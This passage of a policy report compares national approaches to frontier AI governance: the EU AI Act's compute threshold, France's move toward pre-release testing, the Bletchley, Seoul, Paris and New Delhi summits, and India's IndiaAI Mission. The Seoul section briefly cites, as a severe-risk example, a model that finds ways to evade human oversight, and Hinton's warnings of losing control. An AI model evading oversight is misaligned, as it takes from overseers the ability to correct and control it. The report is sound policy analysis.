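| SoftBank's French projects | up to €75 billion | SoftBank | pledge made by June 2026 |
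| Mistral Compute | a cloud platform with Nvidia chips | Mistral | opening planned for early 2026 |
| EU gigafactory, if France wins one | at least 75,000 processors | EU, member states, private investors | first operations in 2028 |
| Mistral and ASML capacity | no size yet | Mistral and ASML | no date yet |
| EFAI | 100 million GPU hours a year | seven states; private partners add €800 million | operations from the second quarter of 2027 |

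### The fight over the AI Act

The EU's AI Act began as a law regulating particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as exploiting children's vulnerability to cause them serious harm, and puts heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many different products.

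France objected, and in November 2023 it circulated a joint paper with Germany and Italy. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. GZERO Media describes the French effort as an unsuccessful attempt to weaken the Act to help companies like Mistral.

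The negotiators settled on two tiers of rules in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this label, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold.

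The Act sets a compute threshold rather than a cap. A developer runs or commissions its own evaluation and can then release the model without a licence. But the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Because of these powers, the Act does limit frontier AI, but weakly and mostly after release.

France lost the argument over principle, but the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute worked in France's favor, because GPT-4 was above it and Mistral's 2023 models were well below it. Developers can still do a lot under that threshold. A model with 49 billion active parameters would have to train on about 34 trillion tokens to reach it. The threshold is a tenth of California's and ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a model just under it would carry few duties in Europe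 but would be illegal under that treaty.

France was no keener on frontier regulation after the Act passed. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed the following July that France was playing down those risks in favour of openness and innovation as it prepared to host the next summit. Macron himself criticised the Act, as Numerama's *L'Union européenne se remue sur l'intelligence artificielle* recorded in February 2025, and wanted Europe to simplify its rules and move faster. In November 2025 France and Germany jointly asked to delay the Act's duties for high-risk uses by a year. The declaration from the Tech Creators Summit again lists simpler regulation among the conditions for success.

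The delay France sought covered AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, not the duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A government can consistently want less paperwork for a bank that uses AI and more scrutiny of the company that trained the model. But in 2023 France had argued nearly the opposite, that Europe should regulate uses of AI and leave models to codes of conduct.

### Evian, Dublin and the call for certification

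France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the summit at Evian in June, a few days after Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. He also wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. He argued that sharing it more widely was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

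His complaint at Evian was therefore partly that the United States had restricted a dangerous model too much, or at least for the wrong people. The G7 leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but such an assessment does not restrict developers. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair held the same week, France and Germany concluded that Europe needed its own AI, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

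EU leaders later held a special meeting on AI in Dublin, where dependence on American and Chinese platforms was a main topic. They heard from Mensch, who runs Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns that humans could lose control of the technology. The choice of speakers fits Macron's own position by then. Focus reports that he called the fear of losing control well founded and said AI should be audited and certified in advance, much as toys are.

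Regulating frontier AI like toys would be less strict than it may sound. The EU bars companies from selling toys without a safety mark, which does block unsafe products, but manufacturers can usually do the assessment themselves where agreed technical standards exist. Under the same system, AI developers would certify their own models against standards that hardly exist yet. Macron later went further by calling for independent testers.

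On 9 November he told the newspaper Les Echos that France was creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation, which it would pursue at European level and urge on the Americans and Canadians. He said companies would accept an audit and certification of their models before offering them to children. RFJ (2026), a Swiss news outlet, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies joining the charter that contains this promise. Clubic's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* points out that the charter is voluntary. It concerns products for young people and is not a binding test for cyberattack or loss of control. France and Mistral also signed the Paris Call, a declaration in favour of independent evaluation, that month.

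Macron made his broadest proposal in an interview that Politico published on 1 December 2026. Kommersant's *Макрон* summarises it as an international mechanism that would set requirements for developers and have independent testers examine powerful models before release. Governments would take the lead, and Europe would discuss common standards with the United States and China. AiF's *Макрон признал отставание ЕС в адаптации к развитию ИИ* adds that he wanted compulsory reporting of serious incidents and a system of liability. He said companies, not individual executives, should be liable, according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat* (2026).

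In the same interview he said that Europe needed its own frontier model and that relying only on American models, or only on American and Chinese ones, was unacceptable. He saw no conflict between the two demands. CNR's *马克龙：欧洲AI发展落后但仍具备追赶条件* (2026) reports his argument that unregulated AI could not be safe and that people would not adopt it widely enough to bring prosperity.

### Has France changed its mind?

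One reading is that France has always had a single policy of testing all AI developers without capping any of them. Macron's reported statements from Evian to December 2026 fit the part about caps well, since he asked for neither a ceiling on training compute nor a pause. A ceiling could hinder the European frontier model he wants, and a pause certainly would.

In 2023 France opposed compulsory duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct without initial penalties. Three years later, President Macron wanted outsiders to test models before release and companies to be held responsible for the harm their models cause. At least in what Macron says, France has moved from trusting developers to checking them, and from regulating only uses to regulating models as well.

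The models themselves may explain this, since by 2026 the American government was treating some of them as too dangerous to share, and Macron had begun to speak of losing control. His anger over access could also explain it. A country that cannot build the best models has good reason to want an international body that examines them, because it would then know more about the systems it depends on and have some say over their release. Mark Scott, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, took a more cynical view, telling GZERO Media in 2025 that France paid lip service to AI rules, and only in forms that helped French companies compete.

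Scott's view predicts that France will favour rules that burden the leading AI companies but not Mistral. Testing before release could have that effect even if every model is held to the same standard. The leaders' models would be delayed first because they would reach dangerous abilities first, and followers could keep training in the meantime. This would give Mistral time to catch up, as would a cap set at the leaders' level. But Mistral would face the same tests once its models became good enough, and a small company would find the cost and liability harder to bear than OpenAI would. A French government that cared only about protecting Mistral would probably have stayed with the codes of conduct it wanted in 2023.

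If a model needs a certificate before release and can fail to get one, Macron is proposing a frontier limit in the strict sense, and France would be accepting a restraint on its own developer. If testers can only publish their findings, his proposal is milder than the powers the Commission already has under the AI Act. The accounts of his interview do not make clear which he means. His comparison with toys suggests the stricter version, but the charter he brought about in November is voluntary.

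The policy may also not last. Macron cannot stand in the presidential election of April 2027, and Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally led the polls in October 2026. Three senior figures in her party told Politico that she favours deregulating AI, according to Srugim's *אלטמן*. The party also wants to favour domestic firms in public contracts and is considering a sovereign wealth fund to invest in French companies such as Mistral. Under Le Pen, France might keep building AI but lose interest in testing it.

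## Why did the Paris summit turn from safety to investment, and what does that show?

The first two summits in the series, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, dealt mainly with the dangers of advanced AI. At the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the host, Macron, announced €109 billion of investment, and the final declaration did not mention frontier models. This shift does not by itself show that a government trying to catch up will lose interest in safety, because any of three other developments could have changed the summit, whatever Macron wanted from it. The United States had a new president, a Chinese company had just startled the industry, and far more countries attended than before.

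### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI. Twenty-eight states and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misused them or lost control of them. The United States, China and all six states in this report signed.

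The signatories set no thresholds and left testing largely to the companies. *The Bletchley Declaration* gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and backed joint work between governments and developers on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). France, Japan and South Korea took part, as did Mistral from industry. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not listed, and it is unclear from the list whether they declined or were not invited.

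Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when the risk from a model counts as severe. All six states again signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that helps someone build biological or chemical weapons, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) mentions a model that finds ways to evade human oversight. The ministers also promised joint guidelines for testing. China attended their meeting but did not join the agreement.

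The thresholds the ministers had in mind were levels of danger, not amounts of compute. They did not say what a government would do about a model that crossed one, so the plan fell well short of a limit on frontier AI. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

Sixteen companies also had until the Paris summit to publish safety frameworks, which they had promised to do when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Five of them came from the six states: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE. Each framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy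 a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that level.

This is the closest anyone at the first three summits came to a limit on development, but it was voluntary, and each company set its own threshold.

### What the Paris declaration left out

The declaration that governments adopted in Paris lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The only risk it names is to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. It contains no thresholds for severe risk and no plans for testing. If officials prepared the proposals promised in Seoul, the declaration does not include them.

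| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris declaration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models | weapons of mass destruction, evading human oversight | none named |
| Thresholds | none | a promise to develop them | none |
| Testing | a responsibility of developers | a promise of joint guidelines | none |
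| States | 28, and the EU | 27, and the EU | 58, and the EU and African Union Commission |
| United States | signed | signed | did not sign |
| China | signed | did not sign | signed |
| The six states | all signed | all signed | all signed except Saudi Arabia |

The companies' pledge fared a little better. The number of signatories had grown to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and the British government was still adding names three days before the Paris summit, according to the update history of its own *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some companies published frameworks in time, including Meta, which released its framework a week before the summit. The governments in Paris noted the commitments but did not record which companies had met the deadline or assess the frameworks' quality.

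The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit to assess the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, came out on schedule on 29 January 2025, and the organisers planned to discuss it in Paris. So the summit did not ignore safety, although its declaration touches on the report's subject only in general words about trust.

News reports disagree about how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories of all kinds. The confusion probably began with an early list from the French presidency. The list in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People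 and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries, which include research institutes, the AI company Hugging Face, and Estonia twice. The European Commission is number 61 and the Council of Europe is number 64, so reporters may have taken their totals from the numbering.

The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), lists Estonia only once, adds Cambodia and omits the private organisations. Its signatories are 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list in English, so 58 is the right number of countries.

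### €109 billion, and a speech against regulation

Macron announced the €109 billion on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, and compared it with Stargate, the American plan to invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure, as the business magazine Managers reported. The comparison is fair if one adjusts for population. France has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and €109 billion was a little more than a fifth of Stargate's announced total. (Most of the French data-centre capacity was still unbuilt at the end of 2025.)

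Macron made his case to investors in a speech the next evening. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, an average of about 10 gigawatts (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He promised to approve projects as fast as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, urged Europe to simplify its rules and asked European companies to buy European AI. He mentioned "smart regulation" once, as a topic for heads of government the next morning. He told his listeners to choose Europe and France for AI, and said "this is exactly what this summit is about."

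On 11 February Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion. It includes €20 billion for four gigafactories to train very large models, according to eWeek. More than 60 European companies had promised €150 billion over five years and asked for simpler AI rules. Von der Leyen counted their €150 billion towards the €200 billion.

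JD Vance, the American vice-president, opened his speech the same day with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead (Shivaram, NPR, 2025). *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reproduces a passage in which he said the United States led the world in AI and planned to keep it that way.

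A country that is behind in AI could take that as a reason to build its own models or to want the leader restrained. Nobody in Paris publicly sought to restrain the leader.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The United States seems, from Vance's speech, to have objected to regulation. It did sign the main statement at the next summit, in New Delhi in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), but its delegate there rejected global governance of AI altogether. Britain complained that the Paris text had too little practical content on global governance and did not properly address national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added only that Britain signs what is in its national interest, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

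Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, suspected that Britain might simply have wanted to please Trump and American investors. That is plausible, but Britain's stated reason is also a fair description of the text.

### What the six states did

France and India co-chaired the summit and helped found Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative to which the French government said it was contributing $400 million. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for wider access to the technology, especially for poorer countries. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French one, had also led a working group on governance. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, along with companies and civil society groups, for seven months. Its task was to map what AI governance needed, including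 safety frameworks, rather than to write rules.

The UAE, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration. The UAE also made the largest single pledge of money. It had announced its data-centre campus on 6 February, before the summit began.

Saudi Arabia is missing from both of the French presidency's lists, although it had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The lists include no explanation. Its absence is not good evidence that it opposes safety rules, because the Paris text contained no such rules. Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye also signed the Seoul statement but did not sign in Paris. Of the 27 countries that signed in Seoul, 21 signed in Paris, along with 37 others.

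### Missed opportunity or wider agenda?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, were also disappointed that it had done so little about risks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, another British research body, argued that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no way to hold companies responsible for harm. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that the discussion of risks had been pushed aside.

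Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged many risks but thought the biggest was "missing out". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of cautious European regulation.

The organisers deliberately chose a broader subject. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came mostly under trust. The organisers argued that AI already affects jobs, energy use and the distribution of power, and that more than a small group of countries should have a say in it. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, warned in her opening address that AI was on an environmentally unsustainable path, which was not a message aimed at investors. Not all the organisers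 were hostile to regulation, either. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", sat on the steering committee, according to the introduction to her *Three Fallacies* (2025).

Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argued that new, funded institutions such as Current AI would matter more than any declaration. He may be right about declarations in general, but governments could have widened the agenda without dropping the work on severe risks. The ministers in Seoul had put innovation and inclusivity in the title of their statement and still agreed to develop thresholds.

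### Did the host's wish to catch up cause the turn?

Macron said openly that he wanted to narrow the gap with the leaders ("réduire l'écart") and that France was back in the race. The timing also supports this explanation. The title "AI Action Summit" already appears in the declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024), nine months before the Paris meeting. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, says in *France's AI Action Summit* that the name change marked the most important shift, from a focus on safety to one on "action", which it interprets as the adoption of AI. The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2024 that France was playing down the risks.

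The name alone is weak evidence, since the ministers who used it in Seoul still expected thresholds to be on the agenda. A wish to catch up evidently does not make a government turn its summit toward investment. South Korea wanted to catch up too, and it co-hosted the summit that produced the strongest of the three texts on severe risks. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and was the sole host at Bletchley, was also well behind the United States.

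Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the summit. Under Joe Biden, the United States had signed both earlier texts, and most of the companies that any threshold would affect were American. The Seoul agreement mattered much less once the US government lost interest. The change of administration explains why the United States refused to sign in Paris, and it helps explain why nobody saved the thresholds.

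But Vance's speech cannot have shaped the declaration. The EU's member states had all endorsed the text by the evening of 6 February, five days before he spoke, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The French had known since November that Trump was coming back, so they could still have weakened the text in advance. If they did so to win his signature, keeping "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title was a strange choice. Tennison thought those words alone made an American refusal unsurprising.

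The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, much too late to explain the summit's turn to investment. Officials had been preparing the summit since 2024, and the three weeks after the release were a short time to negotiate tens of billions of euros for data centres. R1 was also known for needing relatively little compute, which makes it a weak reason to build a single 1.4-gigawatt site. But it rivalled OpenAI's o1 and suggested that a developer outside the United States could come close to the leaders. European politicians began to talk more about national champions, and this surely helped Macron's pitch to investors.

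The guest list better explains the declaration's wording. Representatives of 29 governments had come to Bletchley, whereas the Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Many of these countries had no frontier developers and cared more about access to AI than about testing it. China had refused to join the agreement on thresholds in Seoul, so a text meant to include China would probably have to omit thresholds. Yet China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, along with India, Kenya and Nigeria, so a broad group can agree on a warning. France could also have kept a separate agreement for those willing to go further, as Britain and South Korea had done. And since France and India issued the invitations, the guest list partly reflected what they wanted the summit to be.

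Finally, governments that host large meetings like to announce investments at them. Macron had held an annual event for foreign investors, Choose France, since 2018, and he described the Paris summit as a collective "Choose" event for AI. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that French organisers hoped the summit would bring money to Europe's AI sector. Macron would probably have announced a large sum even if France had already been a leader in AI, so this habit accounts for the €109 billion. It does not account for the declaration, because a host can collect pledges from investors while ministers agree on thresholds.

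The evidence suggests that France chose a broader and more commercial summit in 2024, and that Trump's election then removed the government best placed to insist on the unfinished safety work. France acted partly out of a desire to catch up, but it is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with ordinary salesmanship, because either motive could have produced the same speech.

### No cap was on the table

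In Paris, governments stopped pursuing a plan to define severe risks and agree on how to test for them. They could not have refused a cap there, because none of the three summits considered a ceiling on training compute or capability, a licence for large training runs, or a pause.

A state that worried only about its rank would have had little reason to resist that plan. If governments had attached consequences to the thresholds, the leaders would have been held back first, as they would be by testing before release. Without consequences, as in Seoul, the thresholds would have required little more than paperwork from Mistral. France's neglect of them therefore looks more like a result of other priorities than an attempt to protect its chance to catch up.

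The signatures do not match the states' distance from the frontier either. The United States, the leader, refused to sign, while China, its closest rival, signed. South Korea and Japan signed the same text as Rwanda and Djibouti, which had no frontier ambitions to protect. Saudi Arabia, the only one of the six that did not sign, had no model on the index in 2026 and was probably among the furthest behind. The pattern even runs against the claim in the smaller group that backed joint testing at Bletchley, which included France, Japan and South Korea but not the Gulf states. But those three were also close allies of the United States, which favoured testing at the time.

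## What does India want from AI, and which limits does it object to?

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, in New Delhi, a year later. Its officials ask for access to the best foreign models more often than they promise to build one. They also insist that every country has a right to develop its own AI, which conflicts with any rule that reserves development for a few countries.

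### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. Compute subsidies make up more than 40% of that budget, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, cited in Sahdev (2026), *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*.

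The government buys few of the GPUs itself. Private companies install them in India and rent them out, and the mission pays part of the customer's bill. The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) attributes this account to Abhishek Singh, the mission's chief executive. Users pay around ₹65 an hour for a GPU, roughly 70 US cents. The main exception is government work that has to stay on state-owned machines. For this work, the government is adding GPUs to Meghraj, its National Informatics Centre's cloud.

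The mission aimed to provide 10,000 GPUs and had passed 45,000 by June 2026, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Singh expected about 100,000 by the end of the year. Fourteen companies won bids to supply the chips, which come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon Web Services and Google. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that the suppliers will serve global firms as well as Indian developers.

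If each of the 45,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days. In practice, nobody could run them as one machine because they are several different makes and belong to more than a dozen companies.

Startups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply through an online portal, according to Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race*. Officials check applicants' eligibility, the hours they want and the subsidy they need, and examine large requests more closely. By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects. Of these, 78 went to government bodies, 76 to startups and small firms, and 36 to researchers and students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

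The number of projects had risen to 237 by August, with a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project gets about 39,000 hours, equivalent to running four to five chips for a year. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a task such as giving crop advice in Marathi, but far too little to train a large model from scratch. The whole pool of chips could deliver all 9.3 million hours in under nine days, though that total may leave out time on chips set aside for the mission's large-model projects, which the government counts separately.

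Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Akshita Singh that the government should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving teams, because frontier work benefits disproportionately from scale. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would instead guarantee a basic allocation to researchers working on safety and on Indian languages. Balaji's proposal would give India a better chance of a strong general model, while Subbarao's would spread expertise more widely.

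Sahdev thinks the money should go to data rather than computing. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while India's many languages give it material that nobody else will collect. This is a good argument if India mainly wants useful applications, but it is weaker if India wants to catch up with the leaders, because cheaper computing also helps them and they can afford much more of it.

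### Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model

The mission has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones. The proposed models include speech models from Gnani.ai, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI, according to Sweta Kumari in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. The best-known recipient is Sarvam AI, whose largest model has 105 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Mistral Large 4.

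Sarvam trained the model itself in India, using the mission's foreign-made chips. For its previous generation, the company had adapted a Mistral model. The new model still scored far below South Korea's best, but the tests were mostly in English and don't measure how well a model handles Tamil or Odia, two of India's 22 officially listed languages.

A rough calculation shows which limits would affect Sarvam. Suppose that the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figure assumed earlier, and used all its parameters on every token. The total would be

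6 × 105 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, less than a tenth of California's threshold, and more than nine times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But if the model used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, as many recent designs do, the total would fall to about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would then allow Sarvam to train it, with approval and monitoring, but Sarvam's next model could hardly be bigger.

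The government was also set to receive 1–2% of the AI startup Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam was raising $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15–30 million. Mistral is valued at €21 billion, more than ten times as much as Sarvam.

### Data centres for other people's models

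Investors have promised far more money for data centres in India than the government is spending on AI. Nolan (2026) puts the pledges around the February summit at $200 billion in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The mission's whole five-year budget is well under 1% of either figure, although, as in France, the pledges are still far from becoming finished data centres.

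To attract foreign investors, the government offers a tax holiday to companies that set up data centres in India. Abhishek Singh told The Indian Express that the country should become the "inferencing capital for the world". Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests, so this plan would bring India jobs, electricity demand and some bargaining power, but not a model of its own. Other developing countries are warier of the role. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* quotes Malaysia's foreign minister as warning in September that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions.

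A cap on training compute would do little direct harm to a country that mostly hosts inference. It might help, if companies that could no longer train larger models used more of their chips to serve customers. Controls on chip exports or on access to leading models would hurt much more.

### Guidelines instead of a law

For most of this period India had no plans for a general AI law. In 2023 the government told parliament that it was not considering one. Its AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 called for targeted amendments to existing laws, and a month later the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, confirmed that there would be no separate AI law. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* recounts this history.

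The guidelines set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas, including infrastructure, risk mitigation and accountability. A year later, Mint found that the government had acted on several of the recommendations. It had created one body to coordinate ministries and another to give expert advice, and was still setting up the IndiaAI Safety Institute. It had also amended its internet rules in February 2026 to give platforms new duties on synthetic content, particularly deepfakes. The central bank drafted guidance on the risks of models that banks use, and the telecoms regulator proposed that phone companies report serious AI failures.

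These measures govern the banks, phone companies and social networks that use AI, and none of them restrains the companies that train frontier models. India's approach resembled France's 2023 position that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. India had an additional reason to take this approach, since Indian firms use frontier models widely but train none.

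### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in its series to take place in a developing country. Before it opened, India's Permanent Mission to the UN explained the name, calling impact "the defining lens". It said AI should be judged by whether it helps farmers cope with climate risk or improves schools and public services, or instead widens inequality. It also argued that emerging economies would have most of AI's future users, so "their needs, constraints, and innovations" must shape the technology.

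The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, which it describes as emphasizing frontier risks and guardrails. The contrast holds for Bletchley and Seoul, but governments had already dropped those subjects from the Paris declaration, and India continued that approach.

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers seven themes, and under each the signatories recognise or take note of some joint project:

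| Theme | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| AI resources | a charter on wider access to the basic means of building AI |
| Growth and social good | a "commons" of successful uses that other countries can copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | a network of research institutions |
| Social empowerment | a platform for exchanging knowledge |
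| Human capital | principles for retraining workers and a guide to developing an AI workforce |
| Resilience and efficiency | principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, while "safety", "risk" and "frontier" never appear. The passage closest to these subjects recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but it sets no threshold and calls for no test before release. Nothing in the text concerns slowing the race to superintelligence. The text also recognises that AI resources should be more affordable, but no country promises chips, money or models.

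Negotiators had settled the declaration's security passage before the summit. A draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the final wording. That draft was a revision, so the passage may have been stronger or weaker in an earlier version.

The declaration's mild wording helps explain why so many states signed it. The ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. (News reports soon afterward gave slightly lower numbers, probably because some countries signed late.) All six states signed, including Saudi Arabia, which had not signed in Paris. So did China, Russia, Britain and the United States, whose delegate rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The United States could sign while taking that position, and the text did not address whether to limit frontier AI,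 so signing it does not show whether India or any other state would accept such limits.

### Access, and the right to develop

India makes two separate demands for fairness. One is for access to what the leaders in AI have built. Narendra Modi made it at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, days after the US government had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. He argued that no country is secure online unless all are, and that access to frontier models for cyberdefence should be "broad and inclusive". He then said that "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models", a narrower standard that would include India, exclude China and leave many of the developing countries for which India speaks in doubt. *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, 2026) has the full text.

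India also wants the freedom to build its own AI. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that every country has a right to shape its own AI industry, including through "the development of its own models", according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*. He did not say whether that right has limits. Taken literally, it would rule out a treaty that let only some countries train large models. It would also be hard to reconcile with a low cap that applied to every country.

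Indian diplomats are wary of institutions that consider only AI's risks. When the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented itself to member states in June, India's ambassador asked it to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He said that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the panel's work and that it should avoid prescribing policy. He wanted developing countries to be "not merely consumers of AI technologies" but participants in governing them.

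Jaishankar urged developing countries to act together so that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. He spoke in the September week when Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models, but in his quoted remarks he neither welcomed nor rejected it.

### No pause at home

India's clearest statement on a pause came on 21 September from unnamed officials in Vaishnaw's ministry. They told reporters that India did not need to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it", and that the problem lay with frontier models. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) also reports them saying that India never necessarily meant to build such models. Meanwhile, they were tightening the rules on reporting AI incidents.

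The officials declined to pause because India had no work of the relevant kind to stop. This is nearly the opposite of arguing that a state should resist a pause because it is close to catching up. The officials neither opposed nor requested a pause by American or Chinese companies.

Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute, argued more strongly for pressing on in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. He said restraint at home would not stop foreign companies from selling AI to Indians and would only keep Indian firms from sharing the gains. This is a persuasive argument against India slowing down alone or slowing its adoption of AI, but it does not count against a rule that binds the leaders in AI.

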